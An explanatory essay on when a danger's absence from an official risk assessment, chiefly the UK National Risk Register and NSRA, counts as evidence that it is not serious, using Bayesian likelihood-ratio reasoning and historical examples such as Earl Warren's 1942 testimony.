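# What an official risk assessment's omissions can and cannot tell us

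## Official risk assessments and the argument from their silence

In an official risk assessment, a government or other public institution identifies dangers and judges how likely and how harmful each one would be. In February 2026, the British MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition of one such report, the UK's National Risk Register, would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The new edition came out that July. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives AI as an example of a "chronic" risk, a slow-moving problem that officials assess separately.

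Someone who finds no mention of a danger in an official risk assessment may conclude that the experts looked for it and were not worried. Historians call this kind of inference an argument from silence. For example, if a chronicler who would surely have mentioned a battle does not mention it, perhaps there was no battle. This reasoning is sometimes good, but how well it works for an official risk assessment depends on who wrote the assessment, for whom, and for what purpose.

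### National risk registers

The UK government keeps two versions of its national list of risks. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is classified and is used inside government and by local resilience forums, the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that respond to emergencies. The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version, which the government first published in 2008 and last updated on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, runs the process, but each risk has an owner, usually another department, which estimates its likelihood and impact and then answers questions from panels of experts. The assessment behind the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data.

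The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is intended for people who plan for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary organisations. The 2023 edition stated that it was not aimed at the general public, and the government now sends households to a separate website, Prepare, for advice. Because the register is meant for planning, officials choose scenarios that represent the wider range of possible emergencies instead of trying to record every danger. They then prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, since a stockpile or a trained response team is useful whatever caused the disaster.

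Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of a risk that assessors judge plausible after excluding highly unlikely variants. For river flooding, the 2026 scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. For a pandemic, it is an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population. Officials use this rule to compare risks on the same basis. According to older guidance on compiling the NSRA, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, they might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

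Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 on likelihood and from 1 to 5 on impact, and plot it on a grid called the likelihood and impact matrix. The likelihood score is based on the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, scores of 2, 3 and 4 cover 0.2–1%, 1–5% and 5–25%, and a score of 5 means anything above 25%, so each step up is roughly a fivefold increase. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that the top band starts so low because everything in the NSRA is relatively unlikely. The impact score, which is also logarithmic, combines seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services.

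The matrix only suits acute risks, which are discrete emergencies such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-running problems that do their damage over years, such as climate change or antimicrobial resistance (the evolution of germs that survive treatment). The 2020 register included both, but officials removed chronic risks from the 2022 NSRA, and the 2023 register also left them out. Serious and organised crime had its own place in the 2020 register and lost it in 2023 because officials had reclassified it, not because the crime had gone away. The Cabinet Office put its cost at £37 billion a year or more.

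Since July 2025, the UK government has covered chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. In it, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science describe 26 risks, including AI. They judged that the usual probability-based scoring works less well for these risks, so they used literature reviews, workshops and future scenarios. Each chronic risk therefore gets a description but no probability or position on the matrix. Officials who update an acute risk must still show how chronic risks could make it worse.

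### Financial surveillance and scientific assessments

Central banks and international lenders watch for systemic risks, which threaten the financial system as a whole. In the UK, this is the job of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which sets out its view in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) and presents it to Parliament. Unlike the compilers of a risk register, the committee is also responsible for removing or reducing the risks it finds.

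The International Monetary Fund (IMF) does similar work country by country in its Article IV consultations. The IMF says that a staff team visits the country and looks for risks to domestic and global stability that call for a change of policy. The team usually meets parliamentarians, businesses, unions and civil society groups as well as officials. It then reports to the IMF's Executive Board, and the Board's views go to the country's authorities, so the main reader is the government under examination.

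Central banks and bank supervisors also run stress tests. They specify an economic shock, such as a deep recession with a fall in house prices, and calculate whether each bank has enough capital to absorb the losses. A pass means that the bank would survive that shock if the test's assumptions hold. It is evidence about other shocks only so far as they would hurt the bank in similar ways.

Scientific assessments are the third kind of report. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose members are governments. Volunteer scientists write its reports by reviewing published research, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The purpose is to tell governments what the research supports and with how much confidence. Such a report may omit an effect, or include it without a number, because the research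 on it is thin or contradictory.

AI now has a similar assessment, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which reviews existing research, as IPCC reports do, on what general-purpose AI systems can do and what risks they pose. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the UK government commissioned the report and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. A secretariat inside the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the work, and an advisory panel included members from the countries that took part in the UK's 2023 AI summit.

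### What "serious" means

In an official risk assessment, calling a risk serious is a claim about its probability and the size of its harm, not a prediction that it will happen. One of the new entries in the 2026 register is a cyber-attack on data centres. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5–25%, up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. On those numbers, the attack probably will not happen within the two-year period, but it still belongs on the register.

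Verbal labels convey likelihood poorly. When the government's 2026 guide discusses pandemics, it labels a 5–25% likelihood "High". The same range is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use and that officials apply to malicious risks. Both labels make sense in context, since 5–25% is high for a national catastrophe and low for everyday events, but a reader who sees only the words could get opposite impressions. The numbers are more useful. A 5–25% chance over five years is roughly 1–6% a year, and the entry would not be wrong just because no pandemic had occurred by 2031.

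How serious a risk is depends on the size of the harm as much as on its probability. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to 1,000 deaths on average, 25 times as many as a 20% chance of 200 deaths, which amounts to 40. So someone who argues that a danger is not serious could mean that it is improbable, that the harm would be small, or that the average harm, taking both into account, is small. An omission from an official report might support any of these claims.

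### The argument in four steps

With "serious" understood in that way, the argument from silence about some danger X goes like this:

1. X was in scope. The assessors' rules on subject, time horizon, likelihood and impact allowed them to list a danger of that kind.
2. If X were serious, the assessors would have detected it.
3. If they had detected it, they would have published it.
4. They did not publish it, so X is probably not serious.

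The conclusion includes "probably" because the first three steps are never certain. If they were, the conclusion would be certain too. Refuting any one step is enough to defeat the argument, but it does not show that X is serious. It only removes one reason for thinking that X is not serious, and does not affect any other evidence about X.

The 2023 register has an entry for earthquakes. If it did not, a reader could fairly take the gap as evidence that a damaging earthquake in Britain is very unlikely. An earthquake is a discrete emergency, so it falls within the register's scope. Seismologists have instruments that would detect even small tremors, and officials have no obvious motive to hide the hazard.

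The same reasoning fails for antimicrobial resistance, which is not among the 89 risks in the 2023 register. Officials had certainly detected it and did not want to keep it quiet, since the Cabinet Office's account of the register's methodology gives a toll of about 7,600 deaths a year in the UK. Only the first step of the argument fails, because antimicrobial resistance is a chronic risk and the list was for acute ones. Anyone who relied on the list would have been wrong about a danger that the government itself described as serious.

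The UK government's own statements can be used for or against the argument from silence. Its 2025 progress report on the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations describes the NSRA as the "single, authoritative articulation" of the most serious acute risks, which seems to suggest that a gap is informative. But the 2023 register warns that no assessment can identify every possible risk. Even so, a list can miss some serious dangers and still catch most of them, in which case a danger's absence is some evidence that it is not serious. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the assessors miss serious dangers.

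### Never considered, excluded, or rated low

"The government doesn't regard X as a serious risk" can describe three quite different situations, and the evidence is different in each.

X may be missing because no department or expert ever considered it. In that case the omission doesn't reflect a judgement about X, and the only evidence comes from how good the assessors generally are at noticing dangers of that type. If they are good at it, their failure to notice X is mildly reassuring.

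The assessors may instead have considered X and left it out. This is a considered exclusion, an omission that follows a recorded decision. The older NSRA guidance describes the process. A department proposes a new risk in writing, with its sources, and a cross-government steering group discusses it. If the proposal is not accepted, it goes onto a list of "risks under review". The group may judge that the risk is not serious enough, because it is too improbable or because its impact would not challenge central government. It may also exclude X for reasons other than seriousness, because X resembles a more likely risk already on the list, the description is too specific to score, or there is not enough evidence to assess it.

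A considered exclusion can therefore be strong evidence against a danger or almost no evidence at all, depending on the recorded reason. Outsiders seldom see that reason, and even the guidance that sets out the possible reasons is marked "Official Sensitive". A risk that officials score in the classified NSRA and then cut from the public register is also a considered exclusion from the register, though the assessors may think the danger very serious.

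Finally, the assessors may have listed X and given it a low score. This is a published judgement, not an omission, and a critic can dispute the scenario or the figures. It also matters which score is low. The 2026 guide describes a national power outage as a low-likelihood risk with a catastrophic impact, so its likelihood score does not show that officials fail to take it seriously.

Real documents do not always fit one of these groups. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists 26 risks but has chapters on only 25. It has no chapter on end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone except the sender and the recipient from reading a message. According to a footnote, the analysis of encryption is "under review". Officials had therefore considered the risk but had not published an assessment of it.

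## How far an omission should change a belief

Readers who distrust arguments from silence can cite the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* traces it to an 1895 dispute about boulders. Henry Howorth had suggested that Danish pirates, not glaciers, brought certain foreign rocks to England, and had asked why the supposed ice sheet left no moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at a glacier's front. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied that there might well be a moraine, but that the ice sheet could have existed without one, and quoted the slogan as a remark by a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, on a related question, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered the land and that floating ice had dropped the rocks as it melted. Bell answered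 that so wide a sea would have left traces all over the country, and that there were hardly any.

Bell was consistent, because a missing trace matters only to the extent that we would have expected to find one. The philosopher Elliott Sober worked this out in terms of probability in 2009.

### Three replies to the slogan

Sober gives the example of an expedition testing whether two living species have a common ancestor by looking for a fossil intermediate in form between them. He relies on the law of likelihood, the principle that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. If a common ancestor makes the expedition more likely to find the fossil, it also makes the expedition less likely to come back without it. Coming back without the fossil is therefore some evidence against a common ancestor, so the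 slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is literally false.

The evidence may be very weak, though. Suppose the dig has a 1% chance of finding the fossil if there was a common ancestor and a 0.1% chance if there was not. Finding the fossil multiplies the odds of common ancestry by ten, while not finding it lowers them by less than 1%. Sober thought people still accept the slogan because they treat a very small difference as no difference.

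*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) derives the same result from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of an observation. Let H be the hypothesis that a bear has visited a cabin, and E the sight of tracks in the snow. The proof assumes that the observer is uncertain about H and that E is evidence for H, meaning that E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Not seeing tracks is then more probable if H is false, so it lowers the probability of H, whatever that probability was to start with.

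The proof also requires the observer to take account of everything they know. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally likely with or without a bear, so it is no evidence either way. Seeing no tracks is also no evidence for an observer who never looks outside. In an official risk assessment, the equivalent of looking outside is the assessors' general search for dangers of X's type. Stephens's proof gives the direction of the change in belief but not its size.

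Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, tries to rescue the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" by reading it to mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. To know how much a failed dig counts against the existence of an intermediate species, a scientist has to estimate the chance of failing to find the species if it did exist. That chance depends on where the animals lived, how often their bodies fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and competent people will disagree about all three. Everyone can agree that the failure counts against the species to some degree, but not on whether to conclude that the species never existed or that nobody has looked nearly hard enough.

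A successful dig does not have this problem. An animal that never lived leaves no fossils, so a find settles the matter whatever people think about fossilisation. Strevens presents all this as an interpretation of the slogan, not a defence of it, and admits that it has the rather extreme consequence that, short of a complete search, no amount of fruitless looking would ever be scientific evidence that something does not exist. But the complaint about size is fair, and anyone who draws a conclusion from an omission has to answer it.

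### Coverage and Lange's conditions

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined when the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now" is a good reason for disbelief, and Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) build on his account in *The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference*. Someone who reasons this way must rely on a source that is reliable at investigating and reporting matters of that kind. Goldberg calls this reliability coverage. The source must have had enough time to investigate and report, and must not have reported the claim. The person must also be in a position to receive any report.

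Each of these can fail for a risk register. Someone who consults the 2023 edition in 2026 will not find a danger that emerged in 2025. Someone who has read only a newspaper's summary of the register might miss an entry that the summary left out.

Pedersen and Kallestrup define good coverage more precisely. A source covers a subject well if, for a high proportion of claims about the subject, it provides evidence for the claim if and only if the claim is true. A source can therefore fail by missing true claims or by reporting false ones, as the magazine *Der Spiegel* did in December 2012 when it published an obituary of the elder George Bush, who was alive. When a source avoids both failures for a high proportion of claims, its lack of adequate evidence for a claim is adequate evidence against that claim.

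Historians have asked the same thing about documents. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, sets out the conditions that John Lange drew from handbooks of historical method in 1966:

1. A document survives that does not mention the event.
2. Its author meant to list every event of that class.
3. The event was such that the author could not have overlooked it.

By this standard, the National Risk Register is a poor basis for an argument from silence. It easily meets the first condition, and it meets the third for a hazard like earthquakes, but it fails the second because officials do not aim to make a complete list. Lange did not think such a failure made an argument worthless, since requiring conclusive arguments would rule out many that historians reasonably accept. Lange held that silence could be suggestive but never conclusive, and that each case needed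 its own assessment, and hoped that a historian and a probability theorist would work out how to make such assessments.

The philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed something of the kind in 2014. In the version Milstead sets out in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, the historian estimates how likely the author was to notice the event, how likely the author was to record it after noticing it, and how likely the record was to survive and reach modern historians. The product of the three is roughly the chance that we would have a report if the event had happened. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, that probability stays below 60%.

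An omission is even weaker evidence when information has to pass through a longer chain to reach us. Milstead's example is a Victorian argument that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned them. For such a mention to reach us, Papias and Eusebius would each have had to notice it and record it, and each man's record would have had to survive. If each of these six links has a probability of 0.6, the silence moves a 50% belief by about one percentage point. A risk also has to pass through several steps to appear in the public register. A department has to propose it, the compilers of the classified NSRA have to accept it, and officials then have to carry it over into the public version.

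### The likelihood ratio of an omission

McGrew's method can be applied to official risk assessments with two changes. First, whether a document survives hardly matters for a modern report, but the report's scope does. Second, historians can usually assume that an author would not record an event that never happened, whereas officials do list dangers that turn out not to be serious.

Let s be the chance that danger X is in scope. Let d be the chance that the assessors detect X if it is serious and in scope, and r the chance that they publish it if they detect it. Let g be the chance that they list X if it is in scope but not serious, either through a false alarm or as an example.

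If X is serious, it has to pass all three stages to appear, so the chance that the report lists it is s·d·r and the chance of an omission is 1 − s·d·r. If X is not serious, the chance of an omission is 1 − s·g. The likelihood ratio of the omission is one divided by the other:

(1 − s·d·r) / (1 − s·g)

A ratio below 1 means the omission is evidence that X is not serious, and the evidence is stronger the closer the ratio is to zero. Converting the starting belief to odds and multiplying by the ratio gives the updated odds. For example, a 10% belief is odds of 1 to 9.

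Suppose s is 0.9, d is 0.8, r is 0.9 and g is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real report. A serious danger then has a 35.2% chance of not appearing, and a danger that is not serious has a 91% chance of not appearing. The ratio is 0.352/0.91, or about 0.39, so an omission lowers a 10% belief that the danger is serious to about 4%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 dangers like X are serious. The report lists about 65 of the serious ones and omits 35. It lists 81 of the other 900 and omits 819. About 35 of the 854 dangers it omits, or roughly 4%, are therefore serious.

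If only the scope changes, so that s is 0.1, the ratio rises to about 0.94 and the belief falls only to about 9.4%. Even if the assessors detected and published every serious danger within their remit, the belief would still be about 9.2%, because any such danger would have a 90% chance of being outside that remit.

| What differs from the first example | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief becomes |
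|---|---|---|
| Nothing (s = 0.9, d = 0.8, r = 0.9, g = 0.1) | 0.39 | 4.1% |
| X is certainly in scope (s = 1) | 0.31 | 3.3% |
| X is probably out of scope (s = 0.1) | 0.94 | 9.4% |
| X is certainly out of scope (s = 0) | 1 | 10% |
| Detection is poor (d = 0.3) | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Officials rarely publish (r = 0.3) | 0.86 | 8.7% |
| The list includes many minor dangers (g = 0.5) | 0.64 | 6.6% |

Because s·d·r is a product, a low value for any one factor makes the omission weak evidence. Readers can often look up scope, unlike the other factors. Antimicrobial resistance was outside the scope of the 2023 register, so s was zero and the omission should not have changed anyone's belief. A reader who checks the rules and finds that X was eligible can set s to 1 and draw a somewhat stronger conclusion than before.

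In the row for a list full of minor dangers, an omission is weaker evidence, even though a longer list sounds more thorough. If officials list half of the dangers that are not serious, absence from the list is no longer typical of such dangers and does less to distinguish them from serious ones. If g were as high as d·r, the ratio would be 1, the omission would provide no evidence, and Stephens's condition of genuine evidence would fail.

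I have kept one simplification here, which is to use the same s whether or not X is serious.

Scope rules often include thresholds for likelihood and impact, so a serious danger is more likely to qualify than a trivial one. This has little effect on the belief as long as g is small. For example, if s is 0.9 for serious dangers and 0.5 for the rest, the belief falls to 4.0% instead of 4.1%.

The starting belief matters more. The same ratio of 0.39 lowers one reader's probability for X from 50% to about 28% and another's from 1% to about 0.4%, so the two still disagree after learning the same thing from the omission.

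### Guesses and motives

One objection is that s, d, r and g are themselves guesses, which is Strevens's complaint applied here. The formula also reproduces the asymmetry between finding a fossil and failing to find one. When officials list X, the likelihood ratio is s·d·r divided by s·g, so s cancels. With the numbers above, a listing multiplies the odds by 7.2 and raises a 10% belief to 44%, however much people disagree about scope. When officials omit X, nothing cancels, so every disagreement about the inputs affects the answer.

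Milstead's remedy is to use the highest and lowest values that a reasonable person could grant. For a well-run register and a familiar type of hazard, a generous reader might put s at 0.95, d at 0.9, r at 0.95 and g at 0.05, and would lower a 10% probability to about 2%. A sceptic might choose 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and would end at about 9%. This range is wide but still useful for some decisions. A planner who would prepare for any catastrophe with a probability above 1% should prepare on either estimate. One whose threshold is 5% can't decide from the omission alone and has to find out more about how the assessors work.

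A reader can test whether a risk register would have included X by checking whether it lists other dangers that were as obscure, as hard to measure and as awkward for the government. Brewer describes similar reasoning by the geologist Robert Stern about the history of plate tectonics, the movement of the plates that make up the Earth's crust. Certain rocks form only where plates are moving, and a long stretch of the geological record lacks these usual signs. Stern argues that since evidence survives from before and after that stretch, it would have survived from the middle too, so the rocks probably did not form then. Either inference could be wrong, because something peculiar to the middle period may have destroyed the rocks, and something peculiar to X may have kept it off the register.

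Brewer also thinks that scientists are right to treat an absence as evidence even when they had little hope of finding anything, because this makes them investigate why nothing is there. That is a good reason to ask a department why it left X out, but not to think X less probable in the meantime.

A different objection is that the absence of arguments against a claim can also be evidence. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that under certain conditions failing to find any good argument for a claim lowers its probability, but they point out that failing to find any good argument against it might raise the probability again. Someone who notes that no official report lists X should therefore also note that no official report dismisses X. In risk registers, however, the two omissions are rarely equally strong evidence. Officials seldom publish their reasons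 for leaving a danger out, so a reader would not expect to see a dismissal even if X were harmless, and its absence is almost no evidence that X is dangerous.

Motives are harder to deal with. Writing on early Chinese texts in *Arguments From Silence*, Brooks (2017) accepts that silence can justify an inference, but warns that every occupational group has things its members need not say to one another. An old chronicle may lack a fact because everyone at court knew it. A risk assessment may leave out a danger that specialists take for granted, or one that another team already handles. Officials may also have reasons to keep a serious danger quiet, or to list a doubtful one so that nobody can blame them later. Any of these reasons for silence lowers r, and defensive listing raises g, but the formula doesn't help us judge how strong the motives were.

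### Several silent reports

If one omission lowers a belief from 10% to 4%, the same omission in a second, independent report lowers it to about 1.6%, because the likelihood ratios multiply (0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 0.15). Ten independent omissions would lower it to less than one in 100,000.

Independence here means that, once we know whether X is serious, one report's omission does not make the other's more likely. A second report that copies the first adds nothing, and the belief stays at 4%. If the second team is equally likely to have copied or done its own work, the belief falls to about 3%. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention news agencies, where national agencies rely on global ones, which rely on reporters in the field. A hundred newspapers may omit a story because one reporter did. Britain's public register is drawn from the NSRA, so a reader who treats their omissions as separate evidence counts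 one assessment twice.

Assessments can be dependent even if no team copies another. Suppose that several reports share one set of scope rules, with a 90% chance that X falls within them, but each team detects and publishes independently. Two omissions then lower the probability that X is serious from 10% to about 2.2%, and a few more lower it to about 1.7%. Further omissions raise it again, to about 2.6% after ten. This happens because, if X were eligible, at least one of ten teams would probably have listed it by mistake even if it were harmless. When all ten omit it, the probability that the rules excluded it rises from 10% to about 26%, and if they did exclude it, the omissions are no evidence about whether it is serious.

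### When an omission raises a belief

In Stephens's cabin example, if a friend covers up any tracks, clean snow is no evidence for or against a bear. Similarly, if a suspicion of official suppression is correct, the omission should usually leave the belief unchanged.

An omission raises the belief only when the ratio exceeds 1, which happens when g is greater than d·r. Officials must then be more likely to list X if it is harmless than if it is serious. This could happen if a government publishes routine hazards freely but withholds those that would give ideas to an attacker. The effect is small, though, because most harmless dangers are left off the list too. With s still at 0.9, d at 0.8 and g at 0.1, suppose that officials publish only 5% of the serious dangers they detect. The omission then raises a 10% belief to 10.5%. If they publish none, it rises to 10.9%.

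An omission can greatly raise the belief that a hazard is serious only if minor hazards almost always appear on the list. For example, a register might carry every minor hazard of some type for years and then drop one without explanation. If a minor hazard had a 95% chance of staying on and a serious one only a 50% chance, the omission would raise the belief that the dropped hazard is serious from 10% to about 53%. A reader would first have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as the reclassification that removed serious and organised crime from the 2023 register.

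People who suspect suppression seldom do this arithmetic, and the results can be terrible. On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, testified to a congressional committee about people of Japanese descent in the state. Warren (1942), in *California Attorney General Earl Warren*, called the absence of any sabotage so far "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that the saboteurs were waiting for a chosen date, as the attackers of Pearl Harbor had done.

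Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on Read the Sequences, takes the case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes and explains the mistake. Hidden saboteurs might hold back, but sabotage is even less likely if there are no saboteurs. If saboteurs had a 70% chance of staying quiet until late February, and the chance of a quiet winter without them was 99%, then the quiet was about 0.71 times as likely with saboteurs as without them. It should therefore have made Warren less suspicious. Even if saboteurs were certain to wait, the ratio would be only about 1.01. Warren's theory about timing could at most explain why the quiet was weak evidence of innocence, but it could not make the quiet evidence of guilt.

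Warren took the absence of sabotage as proof of a conspiracy, and he would surely have taken sabotage as proof too. But if sabotage would have raised the probability of a conspiracy, its absence had to lower that probability, at least slightly. So anyone who thinks a report leaves out a danger because officials hid it should be able to say what they would have concluded if the report had listed it. They should also have evidence of the hiding besides the omission itself, such as a redacted page, a leaked draft or a rule against publication.

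Warren did offer other evidence. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, he submitted maps of Japanese-owned and Japanese-occupied land close to airfields, bridges and power lines. When a congressman asked whether the owners might simply have been shrewd investors, Warren said they might, though he doubted it. This evidence deserved to be judged on its own merits, and it was poor. The government removed and detained 120,000 people without reviewing their cases individually. A federal commission, whose report the National Park Service reproduces, later found no documented act of espionage, sabotage or fifth-column activity by an American citizen of Japanese ancestry.

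## How an assessment decides which risks to list

To find out whether a danger was in scope, a reader needs the assessors' own rules. For the NSRA, these are in a methodology note by Cabinet Office officials that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released. The released copy has no date, but it probably describes the 2019 edition. It has the same two-year horizon and seven kinds of harm as the 2019 assessment described in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review commissioned by the Cabinet Office. The Inquiry also numbered the note immediately before its copy of the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019). Officials have since changed some of the rules, most importantly the time horizon.

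### From a department's proposal to a score

Each department keeps its own register of risks, and officials select from these the risks significant enough for the NSRA. In guidance for an earlier edition, the Cabinet Office (2024) made the department or agency that owned a risk responsible for identifying new risks in its field. A danger that falls between departments may therefore have no one to propose it.

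A department can support its proposal with lessons from an emergency or exercise, new research, or a change in circumstances, such as an attacker gaining a new capability. Recent emergencies seem especially persuasive. *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton's submission to Parliament, draws on interviews with twelve civil servants and gives the example of volcanic ash. Ash was missing from the assessment in 2009, although evidence from the 1700s already suggested that such an event was highly probable. Officials added it in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011.

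The proposal goes to the Risk Assessment Steering Group. According to an older document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat chaired the group at the time, and its members included departments that owned risks or would be affected by them, terrorism and cyber analysts, and the devolved governments. The group considers whether the new scenario has consequences that no listed risk has, whether it is much more likely than listed risks with similar consequences, and what adding it would mean for contingency planning. A grave danger could still do badly on all three questions if the government had already planned for something similar.

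A danger must pass four tests to be listed. First, it must be the right type, meaning it would either count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (broadly, something that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security) or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security. Most catastrophes would pass this test easily.

There must also be a credible possibility of the danger occurring in the next two years, which generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. A deliberate attack can qualify without a probability estimate if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK is vulnerable to it.

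Elsewhere the note misprints the threshold as 0.00001%, or one in ten million. The correct figure for 1 in 100,000 is 0.001%, so a reader who relied on the misprint would think the NSRA covered dangers a hundred times less likely than it does. Even the correct threshold is low. The lowest likelihood band in the 2020 register covered everything with less than a 1 in 500 chance in the next year. A danger at the threshold is 200 times less likely than one at the top of that band, but both would go in the same column of the matrix.

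The third test, impact, is whether the danger could cause considerable harm and be a major challenge to respond to. A danger that scores zero on several kinds of harm is unlikely to pass. The fourth test is distinctness. Officials try not to include several scenarios with very similar consequences, so they ask departments for a generic scenario that can represent a whole type of risk.

Once the group accepts a danger, the department responsible for it writes the reasonable worst-case scenario and fills in a spreadsheet, rating each kind of damage from zero to five. The secretariat converts the ratings into a score. Panels of outside and government experts, on subjects from natural hazards to behavioural science, review only the most cross-cutting risks. Officials then use a risk's position on the matrix to help decide whether it needs its own plan or whether general preparations will do.

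Officials score only single events. They describe linked risks, such as a drought that arrives with a heatwave, and compound risks, such as a fuel shortage during heavy snow, but do not score the combinations. The matrix may therefore have no entry for a catastrophe caused by several listed risks happening together.

### What each reason for exclusion implies

A danger that doesn't qualify goes onto the list of risks under review for one of the five reasons mentioned earlier. The most informative reason is that officials judged the scenario to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. Suppose, again only for illustration, that officials wrongly reach this verdict on 1% of serious dangers and correctly reach it on half of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and a 10% belief that the danger is serious falls to about 0.2%.

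But the verdict is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. Hilton, then affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that the threshold makes officials exclude unfamiliar dangers based on extremely speculative estimates. If officials wrongly gave this verdict to 20% of serious dangers of some unprecedented type, the ratio would be 0.4, and the belief would fall only from 10% to about 4%.

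Even a correct estimate might not show that a danger is unimportant. Suppose an event has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. It fails the test, but it would kill an average of 50 people a year. Hilton also pointed out that the government could prepare for some of these very unlikely catastrophes relatively cheaply.

Officials may instead have left a danger out because they judged that its impact would not challenge central government. That judgment is good evidence that the danger is not a national catastrophe, but not that it is improbable or would be minor for the people it affected. For example, local emergency services might be able to deal with an accident that killed eight people and happened every year.

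An assessment may also leave out a danger because a more likely risk would have a similar impact. For example, officials might list one cause of a long power cut with a 20% likelihood and leave out another with a 15% likelihood and the same effects. The omitted cause is still a serious danger. Leaving it out doesn't hurt a planner, because the same generators and water tankers would be useful in both cases, but it could badly mislead a reader who wants to know whether the second cause is worth preventing.

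Officials sometimes leave out a risk because the department proposing it described it too specifically for them to assess. A broader version of the same danger may already be on the list. For example, an attack with one particular weapon on one particular building might be too specific, while the register has an entry for attacks in public places.

The last reason is that there is too little evidence to assess the danger. This gives almost no evidence against the danger. It may give slight evidence if many scientists have looked for signs of the danger and found little, but officials could give the same reason for a danger nobody has studied. Since a department thought the danger worth proposing, a reader who learned it was under review for this reason might reasonably become a little more worried about it.

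### How far ahead the assessors look

Suppose a danger has no chance of occurring in the next five years and a 10% chance of occurring between years 5 and 25. Even if it were of the right type, had an enormous impact and resembled nothing else on the list, it would fail the likelihood test, because there is no credible possibility of it occurring within two years. Its omission should therefore not change anyone's estimate of the 10% chance.

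Which risks an assessment lists depends on how far ahead it looks, and UK officials have changed that period several times. In 2010 they extended it to 20 years, according to the UK Government's *How the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) was carried out*. An older classified assessment, mainly of domestic emergencies, continued alongside the 2010 one and looked five years ahead. Hilton wrote that in 2019 officials cut the five-year period to two years and removed much of the longer-term thinking. They have since returned to five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and natural hazards.

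If the 10% chance in the example is spread evenly, at half a percentage point a year, these rules give the following results for the same danger.

| Assessment | Horizon | Chance of the danger within the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 NSRA | 20 years | 7.5% |
| Older domestic assessment | 5 years | 0 |
| 2019 NSRA | 2 years | 0 |
| Current rules, non-malicious risks | 5 years | 0 |
| Current rules, malicious risks | 2 years | 0 |

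A 7.5% likelihood would score 4 out of 5 on today's scale. The 2010 assessment considered risks over a 20-year horizon, but the National Security Council sorted them into three tiers and chose the top tier as the government's priorities for the next five years.

Regular updates partly solve the problem. The example danger would become eligible under a five-year rule almost at once, as soon as year 6 came within the horizon, and under a two-year rule about three years from now. That might be early enough to train doctors or write an evacuation plan, but it would be too late to build a flood barrier that takes ten years. Hilton gave floods as a case where a short horizon may be inadequate.

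The 2019 assessment looked only two years ahead. In the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), Roger Hargreaves, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, explained this choice by saying that a shorter period allows a more nuanced account of each risk, and that officials are less sure how a risk will change over longer periods. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

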